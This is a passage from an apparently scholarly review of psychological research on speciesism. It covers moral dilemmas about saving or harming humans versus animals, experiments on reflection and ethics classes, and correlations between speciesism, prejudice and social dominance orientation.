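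Asking participants for their reasons helps, especially if the researcher then repeats the question with that reason removed. If a participant mentions the human's parents, the researcher can tell her that this human has no relatives and that nobody will learn of her choice. If she now says that saving either is equally right, her earlier answer wasn't speciesist. If she still saves the human and offers a new reason each time, she may be defending a preference for humans that none of those reasons explains. People don't always know why they chose something, but a changed answer is evidence even when the explanation is unreliable.

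Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise research on runaway-trolley dilemmas for inferring how people reason from what they choose. They argue that this inference needs three assumptions: that participants use only the kinds of reasoning the researcher has in mind, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. A researcher who treats every choice to save the human as speciesism makes similar assumptions, and Ann's concern for the relatives violates the first. Mistakes are less of a concern for the main results. Quinlan and Cohen point out that random answers could produce an even split, but random answers couldn't produce the 78% majority for the human, though they could account for some of the 3% who favoured the chimpanzee.

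### Leaving an animal to die and killing one

Someone who would save a human before a pig may still think it wrong to kill a pig to save a human. Most disputes about animals, including those about farms and laboratories, are about what people may do to them. Study 4 of *Humans first* covered harming a non-human to help a human, but did not include harming a human for comparison.

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in ten studies with 4,662 participants, reported in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick and describes the view that we may do whatever produces the best total result for animals, but that some ways of treating people are wrong however good the result. Nozick discussed this view without fully endorsing it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save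 five, but held that people, unlike animals, have a claim not to be killed.

In Study 1, 905 Americans judged a vaccine dilemma like the one Kahane and Caviola describe, in which killing 10 healthy individuals would save 100 others of the same species from a virus. Each participant read about one species and rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). Participants then stated the smallest number of lives saved that would make it permissible to kill the 10, or said that killing them was never right.

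| Species | Average rating | Said it was never right | Median number that must be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

If people judged harm to animals purely by its results, they should have rated the act close to 7, because ten times as many animals live as die. Their average ratings for animals were a little above 4, the point on the scale that meant neither right nor wrong. If people applied a rule against killing equally to every species, they should have rated the act as low for animals as for humans. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people hold such a rule for animals too, but that it is weaker the less they value the animal. Kahane and Caviola later described ordinary morality as "deontological all the way down",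 with much weaker protections for animals.

An average near 4 could also come from a mixture of people who judge only by results and answer 7, and people who forbid all such killing and answer 1. The last column gives some evidence against this. Someone who judged only by results would kill 10 pigs to save 11, but the median answer was 50. This must be the median among people who named a number, since most of those asked about humans named none. Caviola and colleagues also report that only a small minority put no constraint on harming animals. The median of 100 for humans is harder to trust, because the story used the number 100 and some participants may have repeated it.

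The design answers the zero-sum objection differently from a coin flip. The victims and beneficiaries belong to the same species, so no participant has to choose between a human and an animal. Impartial participants who thought pigs had just as much to lose as humans would, on average, rate the two cases alike. However, each participant judged only one species, so the study can compare groups but can't identify which individuals treat pigs and humans differently.

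Beliefs about suffering explain part of the gap. On a nine-point scale, participants rated a pig's capacity to suffer at 6.79 and a human's at 7.91. The gap persisted in other studies where the animals were more capable of suffering than the humans. People may also have been describing current practice, since scientists already infect pigs to develop vaccines, while infecting unwilling people would be a serious crime. But Caviola and colleagues found the same difference between pigs and humans in a runaway trolley scenario, which doesn't involve a laboratory.

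A rescue dilemma can't detect these protections. Two people may both save the human before the pig, even though one would kill the pig to save the human and the other would refuse. A researcher has to ask each of them about both rescuing and harming to tell these two people apart, with equal stakes in both cases, and include a case in which the victim is human.

### Real mice and imagined ones

All these answers are about imaginary victims. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether such answers match what people do. They brought 192 Belgian students one at a time into a laboratory with an electroshock machine, a cage of five mice and a cage of one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The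 machine did not actually shock any mice. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students who faced real mice, 84% pressed it. Of those who only imagined the mice, 66% said they would.

Bostyn and colleagues also gave the students ten standard trolley dilemmas and asked them to rate how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone to save more people. In the imaginary mouse case, each extra point on this five-point measure multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. In the real case, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. However, students who approved more of sacrifice pressed the real button faster, with less doubt and discomfort. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas help researchers understand moral thinking but are of little use for predicting behaviour.

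Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't establish a difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant (*p* = .32), and the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and called their study an important but "far from conclusive" step. They also argued that the real-mouse group alone was large enough for a 97% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.14. The published result looks less precise than that, because its odds ratio of 1.35 and *z* value of 0.83 imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. The trolley answers may therefore predict real choices as well as they predict imaginary ones, or not at all.

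Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data using the difference between each student's ratings of sacrificing and of not sacrificing. This difference came closer to predicting the real choice (odds ratio = 1.56, *p* = .077). Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction discards information and that the result is still only marginal. Plunkett and Greene argue more broadly that researchers compare answers to different versions of a trolley dilemma to study the mental processes that people share, not to predict what each person will do. This argument can also defend the comparison of average answers in *Humans first*, but it gives less support to using a rescue dilemma to find out whether a particular person is a speciesist.

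Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) criticised the deception. Students may know of famous experiments with fake shocks, and these students were on average 55% sure that no shock would come. Some may have pressed the button because they thought it would do nothing. Bostyn and colleagues had checked for this and found the same results when they left out the most sceptical students. Most students also felt very uncomfortable, which would be odd if they were sure that the mice were safe.

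The size and direction of the gap between imagined and real choices also seem to depend on the harm. In an earlier experiment by Colman and colleagues, participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. In Britain, 91% predicted they would do so and 80% did. In China, the figures were 73% and 49%. Here people were less willing to make the one child lose a meal when the choice was real. Bostyn and Roets reply that the experiment had provided these meals and that the children were far away. These details may explain the difference, but they also make it hard to guess which way a real rescue choice between a human and a chimpanzee would go.

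A later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used human victims and real but minor shocks. According to *Beyond Hypotheticals*, another version of its abstract, 438 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and shocking a third person instead. Their answers to standard dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, but the choices themselves didn't show their motives. When they chose again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. This wasn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone had already suffered by then. Others said they wanted to avoid responsibility, or cited beliefs about whether it is better to suffer together or alone.

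None of these experiments made anyone choose between a human and an animal, so they bear only indirectly on speciesism. If real stakes changed choices about humans and choices about animals by the same amount, the gap in how people treat the two would remain, but nobody has shown that they do. The donation study that tested the Speciesism Scale is more direct, because participants' answers sent real money to humans or animals.

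Behaviour may also not be the right standard. Colman and colleagues observe that the mouse study asked students what they would do, not what was morally right. A student might think she should press the button but freeze when the time comes. Białek and colleagues argue that hypothetical answers can reveal what people think the moral rules are, even when those answers don't predict behaviour. That seems correct for a measure of moral views. But people may also abandon an answer as soon as they see a real mouse because they hadn't properly imagined the situation when they gave it.

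*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that hypothetical moral choices could contradict real ones dramatically, but moved closer to them as participants were given more information about the situation. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that answers to dilemmas predict behaviour "rather mixed". It notes that many studies compared a single answer with a single act, both of which contain a lot of random error. Comparing answers to several detailed dilemmas with several real decisions would be a fairer test.

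### Questions for a better instrument

A better survey could start with questions that don't require choosing whom to help. For example, a participant reads that a chimpanzee is ill and medicine is plentiful, then rates how wrong it would be to withhold it. Elsewhere in the survey, she answers the same question about a human. If she gives both the highest rating, the researcher learns that she thinks both matter, but not whether she thinks they matter equally.

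The medicine then runs short. The participant can favour either patient, say that saving either is equally right, or say that she doesn't know. If she favours the human, the survey lowers the human's chance of recovery until she changes her mind. Combined with the answers to the first question, these answers distinguish Hana, Jonas and Emil from one another.

The participant also needs to say what she believes about the patients, since Ann and Ben could switch at the same point for different reasons. Besides checking that she remembers the two have equal minds, the researcher should ask how much she thinks each would suffer, how many years each has left and who would miss them. If one patient is an artificial mind, the researcher should also ask whether she believes it feels anything. Asking before the choice may suggest reasons she wouldn't have considered, and asking afterwards encourages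 her to justify her choice, so half the participants could answer the questions before choosing and half after.

She then gives her reasons in her own words, and the survey removes them one at a time. Finally, she says whether she would kill one chimpanzee to save five, and whether she would kill one human to save five.

The result would be a profile instead of a score. For example, someone might put humans first only as a tie-breaker, believe that chimpanzees suffer as much as people do, and refuse to kill a chimpanzee for anyone. But a profile takes longer to measure. The Speciesism Scale takes about a minute, whereas participants who answer questions about dying chimpanzees for twenty minutes may get bored or start answering to match what they said before. A researcher who only wants to know whether one country is more speciesist than another may reasonably prefer the six-item scale.

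## Whether the measures follow moral reasoning

A full profile of someone's attitudes would not show whether she had thought about them. A person can give a researcher an exact figure for the worth of a chimpanzee's life after making it up on the spot. Psychologists have looked for the influence of reasoning by comparing the scores of people with different thinking styles, studying the answers people give after a prompt to reflect or a lesson in ethics, and checking how consistent people's answers are with one another.

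### Open minds and warm hearts

Caviola and colleagues gave 242 Americans the Speciesism Scale and questionnaires about other traits. One measured actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider new ideas and revise one's beliefs, with 40 statements such as "A person should always consider new possibilities". Another measured empathic concern, for instance whether participants feel protective towards someone being taken advantage of.

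| Trait | Correlation with speciesism | After adjusting for social dominance orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.17 | .05 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

More open-minded participants were slightly less speciesist (r = −.17), but the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. It also did not meet the strict significance threshold that Caviola and colleagues had set because they were testing nine correlations. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.29 to −.04, so a strong connection is unlikely.

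The correlation between open-mindedness and speciesism vanished after the researchers adjusted for social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. Open-mindedness might still reduce speciesism. Open-minded people may first come to doubt the ranking of human groups and then extend that doubt to animals. The adjustment would then hide a real effect, because it removes any influence that works through dislike of hierarchy. But if people who dislike hierarchy merely like to describe themselves as open-minded, the original correlation was misleading and the adjustment corrected it.

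Even a strong correlation couldn't show that reasoning had changed anyone's attitude. A person who gives up meat may afterwards come to see herself as someone who considers new possibilities, or her politics may have encouraged both the diet and the self-image. The questionnaire also covers thinking in general, so a judge who weighs evidence carefully at work might score well without ever having thought about pigs.

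Caviola and colleagues had expected open-minded people to be less speciesist because speciesism is the social norm and open-minded people are more willing to think beyond norms. If that explanation is right, open-minded people in a society that treated animals as equals might be more speciesist than their neighbours. The correlation would then reflect independence from convention, whether or not good reasoning supports speciesism.

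Education had no detectable connection with speciesism in the same American sample (*r* = −.02). *The Impact of Emotional and Rational Thinking on Two Types of Speciesism* (Broncel, Trojan and colleagues, 2025) found none among 499 Poles, and *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* found none either. However, years of schooling are a crude measure of reasoning, and few schools teach anything about the moral status of animals. The Turkish study suggests that schools there may not raise awareness of speciesism.

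Empathic concern was much more closely related to speciesism, accounting for about 21% of the variation in scores. Part of this relationship probably comes from the scale's items. A person who feels sorry for circus animals has a reason to reject the item about circuses, whatever she thinks about the relative worth of humans and animals. One way to check would be to test whether empathy predicts answers to the item about animals always counting for less as well as it predicts answers to the items about using animals.

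People may reject speciesism because of both their feelings and their reasoning. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues studied 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public. The effective altruists were generally better at reasoning, and the organ donors were more empathic. Both abilities independently predicted helping people impartially and effectively. These are again correlations, and someone who treats distant strangers as equals may still not treat pigs that way. But empathy could make a person notice an animal's suffering, and reasoning could then stop her from dismissing it.

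### Telling people to use reason

An experiment can test whether reflection changes people's judgments by prompting only some of them to reflect. In *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) encouraged some participants to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, telling each group that many people believe this leads to good decisions. Participants then chose between a human and a very intelligent chimpanzee, or between a dog and a pig. In a second experiment, participants said how they would divide $100 between two charities.

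| Question | Relying on emotion | Relying on reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save the human (7) or the chimpanzee (1) | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Save the dog (7) or the pig (1) | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Dollars for humans, with the rest for animals | 55 | 73 |
| Dollars for dogs, with the rest for pigs | 74 | 63 |

Participants who relied on reason favoured humans more and dogs less. If speciesism were a gut reaction that disappears when people think, both preferences should have weakened.

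Caviola and Capraro explain the difference by distinguishing how much people like a being from how much they think it matters morally. In the second experiment, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans should matter considerably more. They liked dogs much more than pigs but thought dogs should matter only slightly more. Among participants relying on emotion, each extra point of liking on a seven-point scale was associated with about $11 more for that side, and each extra point of moral status with about $4 more. Among those relying on reason, the figures were about $4 for liking and $9 for moral status.

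This explanation works better for dogs than for humans. In a third experiment with 435 people, participants favoured humans over chimpanzees, elephants and pigs almost as strongly in liking (5.45, where 4 is neutral) as in moral status (5.61). Switching from liking to moral status should therefore have made little difference to how they treated humans. Yet those who relied on reason still favoured humans more, by 6.17 to 5.70, about the same gap as in the first experiment.

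Participants in these experiments received no argument to consider. The instruction to use reason may only have made them recall an opinion about moral status they already held, without examining it. Caviola and Capraro also acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought a rational person would give. Someone who grew up hearing that fondness for animals is sentimental might favour the human for that reason alone.

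The way the researchers excluded participants could also create a large difference between the groups, even if the instructions had no effect. They asked people what had guided their decisions and left out those whose answer didn't match the instruction. At least in the second experiment, they asked this after the donation task. Suppose that in each group of 100 people, 60 save the human and 40 save the chimpanzee. Suppose also that 40 of the 60 who save the human say reason guided them and 20 say emotion did, while 10 of the 40 who save the chimpanzee say reason and 30 say emotion. After the exclusions, the reason group has 40 people who saved the human and 10 who saved the chimpanzee, so 80% of it favours the human. The emotion group has 20 and 30, so only 40% of it does.

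Caviola and Capraro report that even without instructions, people who said they had thought deliberatively were more speciesist. They take this as support for their method, but the same link is what would allow the exclusions to create a false effect.

Exclusions probably can't explain the whole 0.47-point gap between the two groups, because the third experiment excluded only 7% of its participants. If those participants differed from the rest by two points, excluding them would shift each group's average by about 0.14 points. Even if the two averages shifted in opposite directions, that would explain only 0.28 points of the gap.

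Broncel and colleagues repeated the experiment in Poland with seven donation questions about humans, dogs, bears, fish and rats. People who relied on emotion again favoured dogs more than those who relied on reason, but the instructions made no detectable difference to how much people favoured humans overall (*p* = .90). With 111 people left in the reason group and 136 in the emotion group, the study would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as the $18 in the American donation experiment, but it could have missed one as small as those in the rescue dilemmas.

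The instructions in the Polish study had little effect. Of the people told to use logic, 45% said that logic had guided them, compared with 42% of those who received no such instruction. The study excluded 244 of its 743 participants for failing this check, far more than the American experiments did. If exclusions alone had produced the American result for humans, they should have produced a larger one in Poland, provided that Poles also associate reason with siding with humans. The sample was also unusual, since 82% were women and nearly all had kept a pet. When dividing money between humans and dogs, participants gave the dogs slightly more than half.

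The finding that reflection weakens the preference for dogs has held up twice, with different animals and in different countries. It is unclear whether reflection strengthens the preference for humans, but neither study found that reflection weakens it.

### What students do with an argument

A philosophy class is a better test of reflection than a sentence about using reason, because students read an argument, hear objections and have time to think. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, between classes on the ethics of eating meat and classes on charitable giving. The students in the meat classes read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the enormous suffering of animals on factory farms. They then discussed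 it for 50 minutes and could watch a film advocating vegetarianism.

Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer expected the students to buy less meat. Their co-researcher Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat bad, but reported eating about as much of it.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a similar result for another 730 students, all of whom studied the ethics of meat.

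| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43%, against 29% in the charity classes | 54%, up from 37% before the class |
| Purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat | Fell from 52% to 45% | Fell from 51% to 42% |
| The same purchases in the comparison group | Stayed at 52% | Stayed about the same |

The purchase figures come from campus receipts, so students couldn't exaggerate. But receipts were available for only 495 students in the first experiment and 113 in the second.

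The second experiment also tested whether the film was responsible for the change in opinion. Half of the discussion groups first watched the film, which includes footage of factory farms, and the other half didn't. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35% to 51% with the film and from 37% to 56% without it. Opinions also shifted in groups whose teachers revealed that they weren't vegetarian, so students needed neither the footage nor a vegetarian teacher to change their minds.

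The students may still have influenced one another. At the end of each class, they could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. The reading list was also one-sided, although the teachers presented objections in class. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it remains unclear which part of the teaching influenced behaviour.

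These experiments are good evidence that argument and discussion can change people's views about eating meat, but they didn't measure speciesism. Someone can accept Rachels's argument and remain a speciesist. Respondent A, who gives an animal's suffering a tenth of the weight of a person's and still condemns the circus, could condemn a factory farm for the same reason. If every student who changed their mind reasoned this way, attitudes to meat would shift without any change in moral ranking.

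A considered view should also last. In the first experiment, the fall in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes no sign of a return to earlier levels in the two months of data. The researchers planned a longer follow-up for the second experiment, but the pandemic prevented it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. Those students heard different arguments, so the effect of a moral argument about animals might last longer or might fade in the same way.

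### Changing behaviour without changing the ranking

Other experiments did measure speciesism, but they relied mostly on images and feelings. Banach and Stel (2024), in *Reducing Speciesism*, showed some participants a video of drawings in which humans and animals swap roles, such as a crocodile carrying a handbag made of human skin. In two studies, with 231 and 399 participants, people who saw the video had stronger intentions to reduce behaviour that harms animals than people who didn't. But they didn't score lower on the Speciesism Scale, and they were no more likely to sign a petition for animal rights.

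In the larger study, people who saw the video averaged 2.77 on the speciesism scale and the others averaged 2.58. The viewers' higher speciesism may be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval, from a reduction of about 0.03 points to an increase of about 0.41, makes a useful reduction unlikely. Only intentions changed, so the study doesn't show that people's behaviour can change while their speciesism stays the same.

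*Towards sustainability by reducing speciesism* (2025) comes closer to showing this. It reports two studies, with 603 and 600 participants, of an intervention based on research into prejudice. In both studies, the intervention strengthened people's intentions to harm animals less. Speciesist attitudes didn't change in the first study, but they did in the second, which had more statistical power and also found that participants consumed fewer animal products, as measured a week later. Attitudes and consumption therefore changed together in the only one of these studies known to have found a change in consumption.

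Faunalytics' *Reducing Prejudice Can Lead To Dietary Changes* seems to describe the first of these studies. Some participants watched a video of farming and other industries, some also imagined the animals' perspective, and some also took a bias test set up to tell them that they were biased towards harming animals. The last group's new intentions are hard to count as the product of reasoning, since the researchers had given them a made-up test result to reason from.

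Changing people's beliefs about animals' minds can also change what they do. *Addressing Misattributions of Animal Minds*, a preprint, reports two studies of a short documentary about animal minds, with 266 and 625 participants. Viewers formed stronger intentions to harm animals less, and in the second study they reduced their consumption of animal products more than people who hadn't seen the film. In the first study, beliefs about animal minds helped explain the effect. Ann, who counts all pain alike but thinks animals feel less than humans, should respond to such a film this way. She would treat animals better because she had corrected a factual belief, without changing the weight she gives to species.

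### Animals' minds at mealtimes

Ann's position is reasonable only if her beliefs about animals follow the evidence. Caviola and colleagues summarise research suggesting that the desire to eat meat influences many people's beliefs. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) found that people attributed less of a mind to animals after eating meat. Bastian and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, found the same tendency in people who expected to eat meat soon. Other studies found that people think pigs, cows and chickens are less capable of suffering than cats, dogs and horses.

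The difference in how people judge farm animals and pets could be an honest mistake. It is harder to excuse people for attributing less feeling to a cow when they are about to eat beef, because their meal doesn't change what the cow can feel. They may be adjusting their estimate of the cow's mind to justify what they plan to do.

This is a problem for researchers who adjust for beliefs about minds. Suppose Ann usually thinks a cow can suffer 80% as much as a person, but lowers her estimate to 40% before dinner. A researcher who divides the importance she gives to the cow's suffering by the amount she thinks it suffers will find that she gives each unit of suffering full weight both times. Ann will look free of speciesism, although the importance she gives to the same suffering has halved for a reason that has nothing to do with the cow. If she would never lower her estimate of a human's suffering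 for a reason like this, the adjustment has removed part of the bias the researcher wanted to find.

Yet motivated denial also suggests that people think animals' suffering matters. Someone who gave it no weight could eat beef while admitting that cows suffer terribly, so they would have no motive to deny it. People who play down a cow's mind seem to accept that its suffering would be a reason against eating it, and they could be held to that moral standard if they looked at the evidence.

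People may also know the relevant facts but not use them. Caviola and Capraro note that people believe dogs and pigs have roughly similar mental capacities but disregard this when they justify eating meat. They suggest that the instruction to use reason reminded participants of the similarity, and that they then found no grounds for putting dogs first.

### Conflicting answers and broken resolutions

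A person can hold a consistent moral view and fail to live up to it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that in the first of the two classroom experiments, students' agreement that they planned to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food correlated at only −.22 with their meat purchases. In the second, 43% of the students who answered the later questionnaire said they had pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 33% said they had kept the pledge. The 10% who pledged but didn't report keeping the pledge may have had a clear moral view but lacked the willpower to act on it.

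Among students who hadn't pledged, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and among those who had, 25% didn't agree. An observer can't tell whether a student's two answers conflict without knowing the reasons behind them. For example, someone can pledge out of curiosity, or decline because they already have food for dinner.

Conflicts between moral judgements are better evidence. In *Humans first*, mental capacity mattered more to participants when they chose between animals than when they chose between humans, though the later fairy-tale experiments found no clear sign of this difference. Someone who answers this way needs to explain why mental capacity should matter more among animals than among humans. She might say that all humans share a basic equality that animals lack. That would make her answers consistent, but she would then have to say what that equality is based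 on.

An explanation that a person gives only when challenged may not be why she answered as she did. Schwitzgebel and colleagues mention evidence that people often use moral reasoning to justify conclusions they would have reached anyway. A fluent defence shows that a view can be made consistent, but it is poor evidence that the person reached it by reasoning. It is more informative to see whether she changes an answer when a researcher points out that it conflicts with another, and whether she still holds the revised view a month later.

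### Habit or commitment

Someone who puts humans first out of habit may be as hard to sway as someone who does so after long reflection, but different things should change their answers. Someone with a considered view should change their answers in response to facts and arguments that bear on their reasons, and not because of what they happen to be eating.

By this standard, many people's beliefs about the minds of farm animals are not well considered, because they change when people expect to eat meat. But these beliefs can also change after people watch a documentary, so they can respond to information.

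The preference for dogs over pigs seems to come mostly from affection. It weakens when people are asked to use reason, and many say that dogs matter morally only slightly more than pigs, or no more. A forced choice between a dog and a pig may therefore record a preference that the participant wouldn't defend as a moral view.

People endorse giving priority to humans when asked directly about moral status, and telling them to use reason either strengthens this preference or leaves it unchanged. This is good evidence that the preference is not only a gut feeling. Adults also prioritize humans more than children do, which is hard to explain if thinking weakens the preference, although adults differ from children in many ways besides how long they have been thinking.

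If a belief survives an instruction to be rational, that is still only weak evidence that people have thought it through. People in a society with a rigid caste system might also have ranked the castes more firmly when told to use reason, because they had been taught that the ranking was reasonable. To find out whether human priority is a considered view, researchers would have to present participants with Singer's argument that intelligence can't justify ignoring an animal's pain, along with the best replies to it, and then measure moral ranking separately from opinions about meat. An obvious next step would be to combine the arguments and discussion from the classroom experiments with the Speciesism Scale that Banach and Stel used.

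There is less evidence on substratism, because all of these experiments on prompts, lessons and videos were about animals. De Freitas and colleagues used videos of a professor giving arguments about whether robots could be conscious. But participants' answers about consciousness don't measure how much weight they would give to a robot's feelings if it had any.

Substratism may not respond to reflection as speciesism does. Asking people to use reason might strengthen a preference for biological minds over digital ones if that preference is mainly a way of putting humans first, but weaken it if it is closer to the preference for dogs and comes from liking what is warm and familiar. Reflection could also make participants more doubtful that a computer can feel, so that they give a digital mind lower priority without becoming more substratist. An experiment would have to measure, before and after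 reflection, both that doubt and how much weight participants would give the digital mind's pain if it were real.

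## Whether favouring one's own kind is a prejudice or a principle

A person could reflect for years on why she puts humans first and still be prejudiced, if no good reason supports her conclusion. Psychologists have looked for signs of prejudice by asking whether speciesist people also tend to be racist or sexist. Readers can easily mistake an answer to that question for an answer to the one philosophers have asked, which is whether any reason for putting humans first survives criticism.

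### Racism, sexism and animals

People who dislike one group tend to dislike others too, as the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954. Caviola and colleagues reasoned that if speciesism is a prejudice, people who hold it should also tend to hold more familiar prejudices. The 242 Americans who answered their questions about empathy and open-mindedness therefore also completed standard questionnaires on racism, sexism, homophobia and political outlook.

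| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism | After adjusting for social dominance orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | .42 | – |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Belief that society is fair | .25 | .15 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |

Racism accounts for about 10% of the variation in speciesism scores, sexism for about 17% and homophobia for only 3%. Caviola and colleagues count the correlation with homophobia as significant, but a correlation of .17 in a sample of this size has a *p* value of about .008, which is above their threshold of .006. They treat the equally small correlation with open-minded thinking as non-significant.

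Only sexism, of the three prejudices, was significantly linked to speciesism after the adjustment. Gender may explain part of that link, because the adjustment didn't include it. Men averaged higher than women on the Speciesism Scale (3.82 versus 2.91) and probably scored higher on sexism too.

Caviola and colleagues found that the correlation between speciesism and racism fell from .32 to .01 after adjusting for social dominance orientation, and they take this as support for the idea that a liking for hierarchy drives both attitudes. But their figures imply that racism and social dominance orientation correlated at about .75 in this sample. Random error in the two questionnaires would have kept that correlation below about .84 even if both measured exactly the same thing. Adjusting for a measure so close to racism leaves little in the racism scores that could correlate with speciesism.

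### A common root in the liking for hierarchy

Dhont, Hodson and Leite, in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*, tested the idea of a shared root more thoroughly. In their Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model, people who want some groups to dominate others apply this preference to both ethnic minorities and animals. If this preference, called social dominance orientation, is the only connection between speciesism and ethnic prejudice, the two should no longer correlate when researchers hold it constant.

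| Sample | Correlation between ethnic prejudice and speciesism | With social dominance orientation held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 118 Belgian students | .32 | .13 |
| 198 people in Britain | .19 | −.003 |
| 573 white Americans | .21 | .04 |

In the American survey, a one standard deviation increase in social dominance orientation went with increases of .42 standard deviations in ethnic prejudice and .40 in speciesism. If social dominance orientation were the only link between the two attitudes, they would correlate at .42 × .40, or about .17. They correlated at .21, so the model leaves little unexplained. It leaves more unexplained in Belgium, where the remaining .13 wasn't significant, but with a sample of 118 the true value could be as high as .30.

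Dhont and colleagues also tested whether ethnic prejudice could replace social dominance orientation as the common root. It could not, because social dominance orientation still correlated with speciesism at .28 to .35 with ethnic prejudice held constant. Social dominance orientation was measured less reliably than prejudice, so better measurement doesn't explain this result. Authoritarianism had no significant association with speciesism once social dominance orientation was in the model.

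These were all single surveys, so they can't establish that a liking for hierarchy causes either attitude. Piazza's complaint about speciesism scales also applies. Dhont and colleagues measured speciesism with 12 or 13 items about practices such as hunting, factory farming and whaling. One item calls cosmetics testing on animals "unnecessary", but whether it is necessary is partly a factual question. The surveys therefore link ethnic prejudice to approval of using animals, and we can't assume that its link to ranking animals low is equally strong. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* has the same limit. It reports that among 1,566 Dutch participants, prejudice against human groups was associated with a range of attitudes, emotions and behaviour related to eating meat, and that most of these associations remained after adjustment for demographic differences.

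More basically, a correlation explains why some people are more speciesist than others, not why most people put humans first. The Americans in the third survey averaged only 2.41 on social dominance orientation, presumably on the same seven-point scale as in the other surveys, where 4 is neutral. With a correlation of .40, we would expect someone whose speciesism score was two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, to score about 3.5 on social dominance orientation, which is still on the side of rejecting hierarchy. Most people that speciesist must have some other reason for putting humans first, or at least don't openly favour domination.

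Some experimental evidence suggests a causal connection between attitudes to animals and attitudes to people. Caviola and colleagues cite Bastian and colleagues (2012), who found that pointing out similarities between animals and humans reduced speciesism and also increased concern for marginalised human groups. One explanation is that calling people apes or rats degrades them only if apes and rats already rank low. This connection would be a practical reason to worry about ranking animals low, but it would not show that the ranking is mistaken.

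Ordinary people also associate speciesism with prejudice. *Speciesism, Generalized Prejudice, and Perceptions of Prejudiced Others* (Everett, Caviola, Savulescu and Faber, 2019) found that participants expected a person with speciesist views to hold other prejudices. But in a study of 1,409 British adults, *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation* (Leach and Dhont) found that omnivores were less inclined to get to know a person who calls an animal "someone" instead of "something", and thought that person less compassionate. Only vegans were more inclined to get to know them. If omnivores thought of speciesism as they think of racism, we would expect them to like someone who took care to avoid it.

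### What a shared cause leaves open

Caviola and colleagues use a textbook definition of prejudice, which covers any attitude, emotion or behaviour that implies negativity towards the members of a group. The definition doesn't require the negativity to be unjustified, so it includes a dislike of burglars, and speciesism can be a prejudice in this sense without being a mistake.

Sharing a cause with racism doesn't make favouring one's own kind a mistake either. Suppose a very suspicious woman believes that NASA faked the moon landings and that her accountant is stealing from her. Her suspiciousness led her to both beliefs. The first is false, but someone would have to check the accounts to find out whether the second is too.

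Finding out whether speciesism is wrong requires examining the reasons for it. Kahane and Caviola distinguish Singer's moral claim that species can't justify unequal treatment from the claim that species drives people's judgements, which experiments can test. When Caviola suggested in his summary for general readers that the link with racism might make people question speciesism, one reader called this "a stretch". Another quoted Bernard Williams's defence of putting humans first.

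### Loyalty to humanity

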